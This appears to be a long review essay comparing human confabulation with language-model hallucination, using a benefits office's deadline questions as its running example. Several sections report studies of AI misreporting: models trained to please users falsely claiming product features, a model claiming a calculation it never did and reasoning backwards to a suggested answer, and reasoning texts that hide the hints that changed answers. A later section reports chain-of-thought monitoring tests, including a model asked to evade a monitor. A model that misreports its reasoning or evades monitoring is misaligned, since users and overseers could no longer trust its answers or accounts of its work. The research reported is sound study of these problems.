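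Schnider connects the filter to extinction, an animal's ability to stop expecting a reward that no longer comes. In one experiment, patients had to predict which of two faces would have a target on its nose. Those who confused past and present learned the rule as well as other amnesic patients, but found it harder to switch when the target moved to the other face. A faulty filter is an appealing explanation for why a retired psychiatrist in the clinic kept leaving therapy to see patients who were never there. But Schnider says the explanation is limited, because only a fairly small proportion of patients with momentary confabulations have a faulty filter.

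Morris Moscovitch and Asaf Gilboa attribute confabulation to a fault in strategic retrieval, the process of searching memory and judging what it returns. A question brings up a memory, which is sometimes the wrong one. The person quickly feels, or does not feel, that the memory is right, and then more slowly checks it against whatever else they know. A patient confabulates when a wrong memory passes both checks. Nahum and colleagues cite experiments in which confabulating patients put more false details into fairy tales and Bible stories than other people did. Confusion between past and present would not easily explain these errors, so the experiments favour a broader failure of monitoring.

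Schnider replies that the two checks are distinct. Gilboa tested the kind of judgement needed to recognize that a picture only resembles an earlier one. This recognition produces an electrical signal in the brain at about the same time as the reality filter, but with opposite polarity. Some patients fail both kinds of test. Both theories could therefore be right, and one might better explain why patients act on false beliefs while the other better explains errors of content.

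Marcia Johnson's theory attributes confabulation to source confusion. On this view, people can't reliably tell where a memory came from, so they have to work out whether they saw something, imagined it or heard it from a friend. A patient who gets this wrong may report a daydream as an event. *Distinct roles for lateral and medial rostral prefrontal cortex in source monitoring*, a 2008 brain-imaging study of healthy volunteers, offers some support. Volunteers who more often mistook imagined items for real ones showed less activity in a frontal area close to the damage associated with confabulation. But when Johnson and colleagues compared a confabulating patient with other patients, the confabulator did no worse on tests of source memory. Source confusion may therefore be common in confabulation but not distinguish confabulators from other patients.

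Dalla Barba and La Corte instead attribute confabulation to a distorted sense of personal time, which they trace to a hippocampus (a structure needed for forming new memories) that still works at least partly. They say patients who have lost the hippocampus completely on both sides of the brain have amnesia but don't confabulate. Schnider disputes this and reports confabulation in patients with extensive hippocampal damage. The anatomy is unsettled, but a lack of information is clearly not enough to cause confabulation, because many patients with equally poor memories don't confabulate. De Boer and colleagues compare language models' errors with this sort of unchecked recall, but hold that the mechanisms are fundamentally different.

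### Must a confabulation be false?

Most clinical definitions require a confabulation to be false. In *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning*, Michaelian (2016) argues that this is a mistake, because the same faulty process can produce a true statement by luck. If C had told every visitor that his brother had been in that week, he would sometimes have been right, but not because he remembered.

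Michaelian's example is the "lost in the mall" experiment. In *The Formation of False Memories*, Loftus and Pickrell (1995) gave 24 people short accounts of events from their childhood, one of which, getting lost in a shopping centre, was invented. About a quarter of the participants came to remember the invented event in whole or in part. Murphy and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 123 people in *Lost in the Mall Again* and counted false memories in 35% of them. If one of these people really had once got lost in just that way and the family had forgotten, the account would be true, but the person would have produced it in the same way as the others.

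The philosopher Sarah Robins classifies memory errors by whether the account is accurate and whether the person has retained information from the event. Michaelian objects that this groups two different cases together. Someone who confabulates and happens to be right has an accurate account but no retained information, and so does someone who forgets an event, reads about it in a diary and then mistakes the diary's account for a memory. Michaelian proposes asking instead whether the process that produced the account was reliable and whether it took place within the person's own memory.

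Counting only false statements does miss those that happen to be true, and so underestimates how often the process occurs. But an observer can usually check whether a statement is true and can seldom check how a person arrived at it, which is a good reason to keep falsity in the working definition.

### Inventing reasons

Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. In *The Integrated Mind*, Gazzaniga and LeDoux (1978) describe testing P.S., a patient who had had this operation. They showed a chicken's claw to the left half of his brain, which controls speech, and a snowy scene to the right half, then asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand a shovel. Asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken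 shed.

The speaking half of the brain had not seen the snow, but it had seen the left hand point to a shovel, and it supplied a reason. Michael Gazzaniga later called this system the "interpreter" and suggested that everyone has one. That is a broad claim to base on a handful of patients, and later work has complicated the idea that the two halves are fully separate. Pinto and colleagues (2017), in *Split Brain*, found that two such patients could report the location of an object anywhere in their field of view, in words or with either hand.

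Experiments suggest that healthy people also confabulate. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a stall in a shop where 52 people judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. Forty percent chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. Participants explained their choices by the knit, weave or workmanship. Nobody mentioned position, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

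In another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, students memorized pairs of words and then named a detergent. Pairs such as "ocean–moon" were meant to bring the brand Tide to mind. Across all the word pairs used, such cues doubled the share of target answers from 10% to 20%. When explaining their answer, the students tended to say that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no direct access to the causes of their behaviour and instead give the reason that seems most plausible.

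The stocking result is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, point out that position can't have affected the choice directly. If shoppers went from left to right and preferred the latest pair unless it seemed worse, then "this one seemed better made" could be an accurate report of what decided them, even though that pair was no better made.

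Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) avoided this problem in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* because they knew what each person had chosen. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, they handed the person the photograph they had picked and asked why. In three of the 15 trials, they used sleight of hand to give the person the photograph they had rejected instead.

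People noticed the swap at the time in only 13% of these trials, and in no more than 26% when suspicions voiced later are included. In the rest, they explained a choice they hadn't made. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, though the woman he had picked wore none. People's reasons for swapped faces were about as detailed and confident as their reasons for real choices. The same group repeated the trick in a supermarket with jam and tea, and shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps (Hall and colleagues, 2010, *Magic at the Marketplace*). These choices mattered little, and people might well be more alert when choosing a mortgage.

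### Suggested details and overlooked errors

The wording of a question can also supply a false detail. Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, showed 45 students films of traffic accidents and asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into", "hit" or "contacted" each other. The average estimate was about 41 miles an hour for "smashed" and 32 for "contacted". In a second experiment, 150 students saw one short film, and a week later the researchers asked whether they had seen any broken glass, though there was none. Of the 50 who had read "smashed", 16 said yes, compared with 7 of the 50 who had read "hit" and 6 of the 50 who had not been asked about speed.

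Two-thirds of the "smashed" group still gave the right answer, and some of the others may have been guessing. McCloskey and Zaragoza (1985), in *Misleading Postevent Information and Memory for Events*, showed why guessing matters. In their experiments people saw, say, a hammer, and some later read that it had been a screwdriver. When asked to choose between a hammer and a wrench, the misled group was right 72% of the time and the others 75%, so the suggestion had hardly damaged the memory. Much of its effect in earlier studies probably came from people who had never noticed the tool, or had forgotten it, and accepted the suggested answer.

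In other cases people know the truth and fail to use it. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people answer "two", although they know that it was Noah. Erickson and Mattson described this "Moses illusion" in *From Words to Meaning* (1981). It depends on the wrong name being close to the right one. In *Moses Beats Adam* (1990), van Oostendorp and de Mul found that people miss the error more often when the name is Moses than when it is Adam. People seem to check the question only roughly against what they know, so they overlook a wrong name that is similar enough.

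Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, reported that 88% of people missed the error when the question was in a clear typeface and 53% when it was hard to read. The sample was small, so this is only weak evidence that a harder typeface helps people notice such errors. A similar effect, in which awkward typefaces seemed to help people solve trick arithmetic problems, disappeared when Meyer and colleagues pooled data from more than 7,000 people in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (2015).

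### Guessing, and the freedom not to answer

Guessing differs from confabulation in that a person who guesses need not believe the answer. Survey researchers have studied guessing by asking about things that don't exist. Bishop and colleagues (1980), in *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs*, asked residents of the Cincinnati area whether they agreed that the 1975 Public Affairs Act should be repealed. There was no such act, but about a third gave an opinion. When interviewers first asked whether people had an opinion on the matter, the share fell to roughly a tenth or less. The *Washington Post* repeated the question in 1995, and 43% gave an opinion.

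These answers are not random. *Fictitious Issues Revisited* (Sturgis and Smith, 2010) asked people in Britain about invented bills. Those who said they were interested in politics were more likely to give an opinion, while those who knew more about politics were somewhat less likely. Sturgis and Smith think people work out what the question probably means and answer that. Someone who has never heard of the Public Affairs Act may still have a view on whether governments pass too many laws. The interviewer has also implied that the act exists, and it's usually reasonable to believe an interviewer.

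Overclaiming is harder to excuse in this way, because people say that they know something. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015), in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, asked people how well they knew 15 financial terms, three of which, including "annualized credit", were invented. People who thought they knew a lot about finance claimed more knowledge of the invented terms, even after allowing for how much they really knew. A warning that some terms were fictitious did not weaken this link, so they probably weren't just showing off. In another experiment, an easy geography quiz made some people feel expert, and they then claimed to know more towns that don't exist. People who feel at home in a subject may mistake the familiar sound of a term like "annualized credit" for knowledge of it.

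Offering a "don't know" option reduces such answers, but some people who choose it probably have an opinion and want to avoid the effort of working it out. In *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, Krosnick and colleagues (2002) analysed nine experiments in household surveys. The option especially attracted people with less education and people near the end of a long interview, and it did not make the remaining answers more consistent.

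Asher Koriat and Morris Goldsmith studied the same choice with questions that have right answers. In *Memory in Naturalistic and Laboratory Contexts* (1994), they made some people answer every general-knowledge question and let others skip, with a reward for each correct answer and an equal penalty for each error. When people had to recall the answer themselves, being allowed to skip raised the share of correct answers among those they gave from roughly half to roughly three-quarters. Skipping lost them very few correct answers, so most of the answers they withheld were wrong.

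*Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy* (1996) examined how people decide whether to answer a question. Participants first answered every question and rated their confidence, then went through the questions again with the option to skip. Their confidence predicted almost perfectly which answers they would give the second time. For some participants, the penalty for an error was ten times the reward for a correct answer, and they required more confidence before answering. They made fewer errors but also withheld more correct answers. Kalai and colleagues want language models to make the same trade-off when a question states a penalty for errors.

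People can also answer less precisely. In *Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting* (2002), Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer found that people who are unsure of an exact figure often choose a range they think is likely to contain it. A clerk who can't remember whether claimants have 28 or 30 days to appeal can say "about four weeks, but check your letter". This helps the claimant more than saying nothing, and is less risky than guessing the exact number.

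Whether skipping questions improves people's accuracy depends on their having some sense of when they are wrong. Koriat and Goldsmith also tested this, by including questions to which a wrong answer tends to come to mind and feel right, as "Sydney" does when someone asks for the capital of Australia. People were confident in these wrong answers and gave them instead of skipping, so being allowed to skip improved their accuracy much less.

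## How far does the likeness between model and person hold?

A person who answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia and a model that gives a 30-day limit as "60 days" both state something false fluently when "I don't know" would have been better. De Boer and colleagues find the likeness mainly in such observable behaviour, not in the mechanisms behind it. Tremblay, Marois and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Minds*, see more in common and challenge the sharp divide usually drawn between human and artificial cognition.

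| Feature | People | Language models | Likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A gap in memory, a leading question or pressure to answer | A fact that the training data lacked or rarely contained, or a false premise in the question | Close |
| Source of the content | Real memories out of place, and general knowledge of how things usually go | Patterns in the training text, and whatever the conversation contains | Partial |
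| Monitoring | Most people have a working check, which brain damage can impair | Signals of uncertainty exist but often don't stop the answer | Partial |
| Belief and intent | Confabulators usually believe what they say and don't mean to deceive | Nobody has shown belief or intent in the human sense | Slight |
| Repeating the question | Some false beliefs persist and guide what the person does | Some errors disappear when the user rewords the question, and others remain | Partial |
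| Correction and incentives | Healthy people can learn from a correction, and withhold doubtful answers when errors cost more | A correction in one conversation usually leaves the model unchanged, and stated penalties help too little | Slight |
| Reach | Usually the people whom one person advises | Possibly everyone who uses the same model | Slight |

### Triggers and content

Models and people are most alike in what triggers their errors. One trigger is missing information. C, the patient with Korsakoff's syndrome, had no usable memory of his ten weeks in hospital, and DeepSeek-V3 apparently had no record of Adam Kalai's birthday. Another trigger is a leading question. De Boer and colleagues compare the film viewers who remembered broken glass with models given the prompt "Explain why vaccines cause autism", which presupposes a falsehood. They add that models, like people, may answer "two"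 to the question about Moses and the ark.

An experiment in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) comes closer to the studies of planted memories. Researchers gave models documents containing wrong answers and examined 2,763 responses that followed the document. In some of these, the model also wrote in its reasoning that it knew the wrong answer independently of the document. Llama 4 Maverick did this far more often than the others, in 15.2% of its responses, or about 9% after a correction. When one document wrongly linked The Hague with Douglas County, the model wrote that it had found a village called The Hague in Douglas County, Nebraska. People in the shopping-centre experiment also came to remember an event that somebody had suggested, but they had to rely on memory, whereas the model still had the false document in its input.

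The content of the answers differs more. Most of the confabulations that Dalla Barba and La Corte recorded came from the patient's own life, and C really had been an aircraft technician. A model has no life to draw on, so a chatbot statement such as "I also grew up around the elderly" must be false. *Relational Positioning as a Measurable Risk Object* (2026) calls this "self-confabulation". An instruction can remove the behaviour, and how often it appears depends heavily on the conversation. The paper's first test found almost none, because its dialogues encouraged users to rely on the chatbot rather than swap personal stories with it. These statements sound a lot like C's, but C was misdating a real job, while the chatbot is presumably reusing the way people write about themselves.

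Model and person are more alike when it comes to general facts. De Boer and colleagues point out that people also fill gaps from their knowledge of how things usually go. A clerk who has forgotten an appeal deadline may settle on 28 days because many deadlines are 28 days, and a model may output "28" for much the same reason.

### Monitoring

According to most recent theories, confabulation occurs when a checking process fails. De Boer and colleagues compare the working process to an editor who tests each memory against the person's other memories, and they say that language models have no built-in fact-checking. Marcus, in *Humans versus Machines*, goes further and says that language models never check facts, because the same statistical process produces both their true and false statements.

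Some models have internal signals that they lack an answer, and these can lead them to decline, so "never" is too strong. Developers can also have a model search for documents or review a draft before it replies. De Boer and colleagues mention rudimentary self-monitoring in recent models and call the parallels with people provisional.

Marcus is right about the single process, though, and here models differ from patients who confabulate. Brain damage has impaired a check in these patients that most people have, and some of Schnider's patients recovered it. A model can guess and give a false answer without any such damage.

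### Belief and intent

The confabulating woman who packed her suitcase to go and feed her little boy was not pretending. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) describes model output only as a possible "structural analog" of confabulation.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to measure something like belief in a model. They treated the probability the model assigned to a statement in a multiple-choice question as its "internal belief" and compared it with what the model told a user. Their index is 1 minus the absolute value of the correlation between the two. It is near 0 if the model's claims follow its probabilities, as in an honest mistake, or systematically reverse them, as in a lie, and near 1 if the claims have little to do with the probabilities.

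Liang and colleagues compared small Llama models before and after training for immediate user satisfaction in a simulated shop. When the model had no information about a feature the user wanted, it claimed that the product had the feature in 20.9% of cases before the training and 84.5% afterwards. When it had information that the feature was missing or unsuitable, such claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. Their "bullshit index", a measure of indifference to truth, also rose by 0.285. They conclude that the training weakened the model's commitment to reporting the truth more than it confused the model about what was true.

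This resembles a salesman's patter more than C's sincere mistakes. The models were small, they were trained only to please, and a probability in a multiple-choice test is at best a stand-in for belief. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a model's false statements are sincere in the way a patient's are.

### Repeating the question

Kim and colleagues sorted model errors into two kinds by repeating each question a model got wrong, using 30 paraphrases along with different instructions and temperature settings. If any version produced the right answer, they called the error a "semantic illusion", a name taken from research on the Moses question. If every version produced a confident wrong answer, they called it a "confabulation". Their use of the word implies nothing about belief, and a confabulation may turn out to be a semantic illusion if someone finds a paraphrase that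 produces the right answer.

Rewording the question rarely helped, even with semantic illusions. For the typical question, about one paraphrase in six got the right answer from the Gemma model, and about one in eight from the Llama model. The Llama model repeated its exact wording across settings only 34% of the time, but the label for the error stayed the same 85% of the time. Wrong answers can therefore vary, as with DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays, or stay the same, so a claimant who asks twice and gets "60 days" both times has learned little about whether that is correct.

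Confabulating patients can also be persistent, as Schnider's retired psychiatrist was. When healthy people are asked a question again, however, their second answer is not independent of the first, because they remember what they said and may take the repetition as a hint that it was wrong. A chatbot asked again in a new conversation usually has no access to the previous one.

### Correction and incentives

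A clerk who learns from a colleague that a deadline is 30 days can give the next claimant the right answer. *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes* (Pantsar and Fabry, 2024) observes that a chatbot often produces an apology when a user points out an error. But the correction normally affects only that conversation and leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so the next claimant may get the same error. An office that corrects the page its chatbot retrieves, however, may fix the answer for everybody at once.

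People and models both withhold more answers when errors have worse consequences, though models don't do this nearly enough. A person can foresee losing money or their reputation, while a model's incentives come from rewards during training and words in a prompt.

Those words can make the problem worse. Liang and colleagues told AI assistants to serve both a user and an institution with its own interests, which is roughly the position of a public chatbot. Unverified claims rose by 26.1% for GPT-4o-mini and 26.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. However, a language model labelled the claims, and people often disagreed about which ones were unverified, so these figures are less reliable than the results from the simulated shop.

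### Reach

Suppose 100 clerks each have an independent 3% chance of misremembering a deadline. On average, three of them will mislead claimants, and a colleague may well notice. Now suppose one model answers for all 100 and has a 3% chance of consistently giving the wrong deadline. The average error rate is the same, but if the model is wrong, every claimant who asks gets the wrong deadline, and no clerk gives a different answer that might expose the mistake.

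Checking an answer against a second model may not expose a hallucination. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) reports quite similar hallucinations from ChatGPT 4 and 4o, Llama 3, Claude and Gemini when given the same prompts, though the trial was informal and the models are now old. Clerks aren't fully independent of one another either, since one mistake in a training manual can mislead all of them.

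### Which word fits?

Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, prefer "confabulation" to "hallucination" because a model makes things up from learned patterns and does not perceive them. They deny that the term humanizes the machine, since they use it to describe the technology more accurately and attribute no empathy or motives to it. They also compare a model to the brain's left hemisphere working without the right hemisphere's grasp of context, which human oversight could supply.

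Smith and colleagues count it as an advantage that "confabulation" does not imply consciousness. But a confabulating patient is conscious and believes the story, so the word avoids falsely suggesting that a model perceives things but falsely suggests that it believes them. Pantsar and Fabry add that confabulation in the strict, memory-based sense means seeming to remember an event from one's own past, and a chatbot has no such past. Smith and colleagues also think that the randomness in a model's output probably explains its false details. Kim and colleagues found errors that persisted even when the model always picked the most probable token, which counts against this explanation.

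De Boer and colleagues avoid much of this criticism by claiming only that the behaviour is similar, but the word then explains little. They try to make it explain more by describing both brains and models as systems that predict under uncertainty, but this description is so broad that it also covers weather forecasting.

Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) take a more positive view in *Confabulation*, defining confabulation as an impulse to tell a coherent story even when details are lacking. They used a program to score how story-like replies were, from 0 to 1. In FaithDial, a set of dialogues, hallucinated replies averaged 0.620 and truthful ones 0.518, but people had written those replies, so the gap is weak evidence about models. In HaluEval, where ChatGPT wrote the hallucinated replies, the averages were very close, at 0.655 and 0.638. More story-like replies also tended to be more coherent,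 but this link explained almost none of the variation. Invention is useful for writing fiction or imagining how a policy might go wrong, but not for answering a claimant who asks for a deadline.

In 2024 the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater proposed calling ChatGPT's output "bullshit", in Harry Frankfurt's technical sense of speech produced with indifference to the truth. They distinguish "hard" bullshit, which aims to mislead people about the speaker's agenda, from "soft" bullshit, which has no such aim. They argue that ChatGPT's output, including its correct answers, is at least soft bullshit because its designers built it to produce convincing text.

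Pantsar and Fabry object that even soft bullshit presupposes a speaker with an agenda. *The Polite Liar* (2025) avoids this problem by allowing for "bullshit without bullshitter", produced by any process that is rewarded for being convincing regardless of accuracy. In *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, Routledge (2025) replies that Hicks and colleagues' argument has implausible implications, and that calling the output bullshit hampers efforts to reduce harm in education.

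The experiments by Liang and colleagues suggest a further objection. If one kind of training sharply increases indifference to truth, then a model's indifference depends partly on its training, and training that rewards abstention might reduce it. A word that covers every answer, right or wrong, also does not help a claimant decide which answers to check.

"Fabrication" has more support among researchers, 40.46% of whom preferred it in a study that Kim and colleagues cite. It doesn't imply anything about perception or memory, and it describes an invented reference well. In ordinary English, though, it often suggests deliberate invention, as in scientific fraud.

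Pantsar and Fabry would drop all these mental metaphors and call such output "inaccurate" or "wrong". They suspect that "hallucination" helps companies hide a weakness in their products, and they worry that some people will take it literally. "Wrong" is the better word for a notice to the public. But last year's benefit rate and a miscounted date are also wrong, and they need different remedies from an invented deadline. Researchers need a term that separates these cases. If they define it clearly, its origin matters less, as with "bug" for a software fault.

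### The same test for people and models

The comparisons of models and people that have results concern word lists and card games more than confabulation. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) applies a classic test of false memory to a language model. In the human version, people study a list of related words, such as "bed", "rest" and "dream", and later often remember "sleep", which was not on the list. The model recognized every word it had been given. It also wrongly accepted 11.4% of the unlisted words that the lists suggested, compared with 5.3% of other unlisted words. The paper calls this highly consistent with the human effect, but only the direction is the same. In Roediger and McDermott's 1995 experiments, people accepted the suggested words about as often as words they had studied.

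*A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (De Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) compares six open models with published human results on standard psychological tasks. In one task, the player uses feedback to work out a rule for sorting cards, and the rule changes without notice. People sort 70% to 80% of the cards correctly, while the models sorted 27% to 44% correctly. Between 31% and 50% of the models' choices followed an old rule.

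This is similar to how the patients struggled when Schnider changed a rule. But those patients could learn the first rule, whereas the models did not improve the longer a rule stayed in force. The models also hardly resemble patients with severe memory loss, since they could repeat 50 digits in order, while people manage about seven. The models date from 2024 and answered without reasoning step by step, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems.

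A project led from the University of Ljubljana aims to compare AI confabulation directly with human cognition. The Slovenian research agency, ARIS, lists Gregor Strle as its head. One study from the project tested a model but did not give people the same prompts. In *Human Annotation and Evaluation of Confabulations in Large Language Models*, Česnik, Kapelj and Vidmar gave Llama 3.1 8B prompts designed to provoke confabulation, which they define as presenting unsupported, fabricated or misleading information as factual. Three students judged 608 responses and labelled 359 (59%) as confabulated.

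Šardi and Repovš (2025), in *Development and Validation of a Paradigm for Eliciting Confabulation*, propose the missing comparison, in which people would respond to ambiguous or misleading memory cues and models would get parallel tasks. They expect models to confabulate more when a prompt is vague, but there are no results yet. Schnider's questions about Princess Lolita and water-coves would also make a simple test, because researchers already know how healthy people answer them.

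### "People make things up too"

This defence of chatbots appeared soon after ChatGPT's release. Crooked Timber's *What CHATGPT Reveals about the Collapse of Political/Corporate Support for Humanities/Higher Education* (2023) suggested that ChatGPT's bluffing might be "all-too-human", since people may not often admit ignorance in conversation either. Marcus replies that human error does not excuse or fix the machine's limitations.

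That is a fair reply to an engineer who wants to build a reliable system. But a public office may have to choose between a chatbot and a clerk, or between a chatbot and a phone that nobody answers, and then human error matters. It would be unreasonable to reject a chatbot for one false answer in a hundred if clerks gave three and the two were otherwise alike. This argument works only if the chatbot and the clerk have similar error rates, give similar warning signs and are similarly accountable.

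A fair comparison of error rates needs the same questions and the same freedom to say "I don't know". The 59% from Ljubljana can't be compared with the third of Cincinnati residents who gave an opinion on a nonexistent law, because the two studies used different questions, each meant to draw out unfounded answers. Models should also be compared with people an office would put at an enquiry desk. That excludes C, who would have made things up there too.

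Even a fair comparison of error rates is not enough, because people catch some errors before they do harm. If clerks give false answers 6% of the time and people catch half of these, 3% of all the clerks' answers are uncaught errors. If a chatbot gives false answers only 4% of the time but people catch just a tenth of them, 3.6% of its answers are uncaught errors, so it misleads more people than the clerks do even though it is more accurate.

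How many errors people catch depends partly on warning signs. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) found that models from four open families, when asked how confident they were, reported moderate confidence in correct answers and high confidence in fabrications. In a random pair of one correct and one fabricated answer, the correct one would have the higher stated confidence only about 28% to 36% of the time, so a claimant who trusted the more confident answer would be right less often than one who tossed a coin.

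*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* reports a less bleak result: models expressed suitable uncertainty on 37% to 69% of the questions they had little basis for answering. People's warning signs can fail too, as they did with MG's radiologist. But when people can skip questions, the answers they withhold are usually wrong. A chatbot should have to show a similar ability to withhold wrong answers on the office's own questions before anyone assumes its errors are as easy to notice as a clerk's.

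Model and person differ most clearly in accountability. A clerk can explain where a deadline came from and can face consequences for carelessness. Özer (2026), in *The Epistemic Crisis of Artificial Intelligence as an Agent Without Responsibility*, describes AI as an agent that lacks this responsibility. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) holds that chatbots cannot make genuine assertions. If so, a chatbot can't vouch for a deadline as a clerk can. The office can still take responsibility for its chatbot's answers, as it would for a clerk's. If it refuses, a claimant who misses a deadline because of the chatbot is worse off than one misled by a clerk, even if the chatbot makes fewer mistakes.

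## Can a model say truly why it gave an answer?

A clerk can usually name the page a deadline came from. A chatbot will also answer when asked for its source, but its answer may be false even when the deadline is right. Suppose a chatbot correctly tells a claimant that she has 30 days. She asks how it got that number, and it replies that it checked the current regulations. If the system fetched no document, that reply is false.

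Anyone can check the deadline in the regulations, but the claimant can't inspect the computation that produced the chatbot's answer. People misreport their reasons too, so it would be unfair to compare the chatbot with a clerk who always knows his own. Shoppers who chose among identical stockings praised the knit of the pair they picked, and people handed a photograph they hadn't chosen gave reasons for choosing it.

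### An explanation is more generated text

A model produces an explanation the same way it produces any other text, one token at a time. Researchers call the explanation faithful if it reflects the computation that led to the answer, which is different from being faithful to a source document. The network can still use traces of the earlier computation while it writes the explanation, but nothing in the procedure makes it do so.

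Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 did not match the computation they traced. The model correctly answered 95, using two parallel paths. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other used a memorized fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. When they asked the model how it got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

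They think the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training text, but it developed its way of adding during training without an example to copy. Other models besides Claude also add differently from the method taught in school. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix and add by manipulating it.

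Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, which it couldn't do. In one version, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the researchers found no sign of a real calculation when they traced its processing. In another, the user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model then worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 and presenting 0.8 as the cosine.

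The tracing misses a lot, so a real calculation could have gone undetected. A simpler check is more convincing. When the researchers changed the answer the user suggested, the model's written working changed to arrive at the new one. When the problem instead needed the square root of 0.64, which the model can compute, it reached the right result whatever the user suggested.

### Hints that change the answer

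Researchers can run this kind of check without looking inside a model, as Turpin and colleagues did in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they showed models a few multiple-choice examples in which the right answer always came first. The models followed this pattern on new questions, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, but their written reasoning did not mention it.

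Reasoning models write out a long "thinking" text before they answer, but this text can omit what changed the answer. In 2025, Anthropic tested two of these models by adding six kinds of hint to exam questions, and *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports the results. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking text acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. The texts that left the hint out tended to be longer, so length is not evidence that an explanation is complete.

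Young then ran a similar test on 12 open models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, then again with a hint that pointed to a wrong option, such as a sentence attributing that option to a Stanford professor. If the model switched to the hinted option, Young counted the answer as influenced, and another model judged whether the thinking text openly relied on the hint. The judge found that it did in 69.7% of 10,276 such cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and bigger models did not reliably have higher rates.

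Models acknowledged the hint 79.4% of the time when it was a supposedly stolen answer key, 53.9% when it was the professor's opinion, and only 35.5% when it was a claim that the model had chosen the option before. This is a problem for a benefits office, where the most likely hints are a senior colleague's opinion on file or a record of an earlier refusal, which resemble the two kinds that models acknowledged less often.

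The exact percentages deserve little weight. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its score in Anthropic's. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a looser standard of acknowledgement and changes to the model may explain the gap. A second automatic method of judging the same cases raised the overall figure from 69.7% to 82.6%. A model may also switch to the hinted option for an unrelated reason, in which case omitting the hint is accurate. But every model in the test failed to mention some hints that seem to have changed its answer.

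Users often see only the final answer, which discloses much less than the thinking text. Using a rough keyword count, Young found that about 87.5% of thinking texts and 28.6% of final answers mentioned the hint. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that, of 10,506 cases, 55.4% mentioned the hint only in the thinking text and 11.8% mentioned it nowhere. An office that stores only the final answers would throw away most of the evidence about what influenced them.

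The thinking text affects the answer. In experiments described in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers planted sentences such as "I should avoid Lincoln" in it. Models gave the expected answer more than 99% of the time without the planted sentences, and much less often with them. When the researchers asked about the change, the models seldom mentioned the planted reasoning.

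*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning text can be faithful without mentioning the hint. That is partly right, since every explanation leaves things out, and an omission is not a false statement. But *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases in which models used a hint while denying that the question contained one. And if a colleague's note decided the outcome, an official needs to know that, even if the rest of the explanation is accurate.

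The question remains open for newer models. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's in tests that asked the model to evade monitoring, partly because Astra can solve problems with fewer written steps. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, point out that hint tests detect only one kind of unfaithfulness, where the text rationalizes an answer the model had already reached. The text may also accompany a computation without describing it, or carry information in its exact wording that a reader can't see. Researchers test for these other two kinds by altering or paraphrasing the text and checking whether performance drops. As of October 2026, no leading developer had reported results for all three kinds.

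### When models report their own states correctly

A model's statements about itself are not always inventions. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) sets four conditions for a genuine report. First, the report must be accurate. Second, it must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report. A model that calls itself a neural network is accurate, but it may only be repeating a phrase from training. Third, the state must affect the report from inside the network, not through text the model has already written and can read back. Fourth, the model must register the state internally before describing it, rather than just produce a word that the state makes likely. Lindsey's experiments give only indirect evidence on this last condition.

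To look for such reports, Lindsey planted known states in a model. One was a pattern for "dust", made by recording the model's internal activity in response to "Tell me about dust" and subtracting its average activity for other words. Lindsey then added the pattern to the network while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time. It had to report the injection before using the word, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own text. In 100 trials with nothing planted, it never reported an injection.

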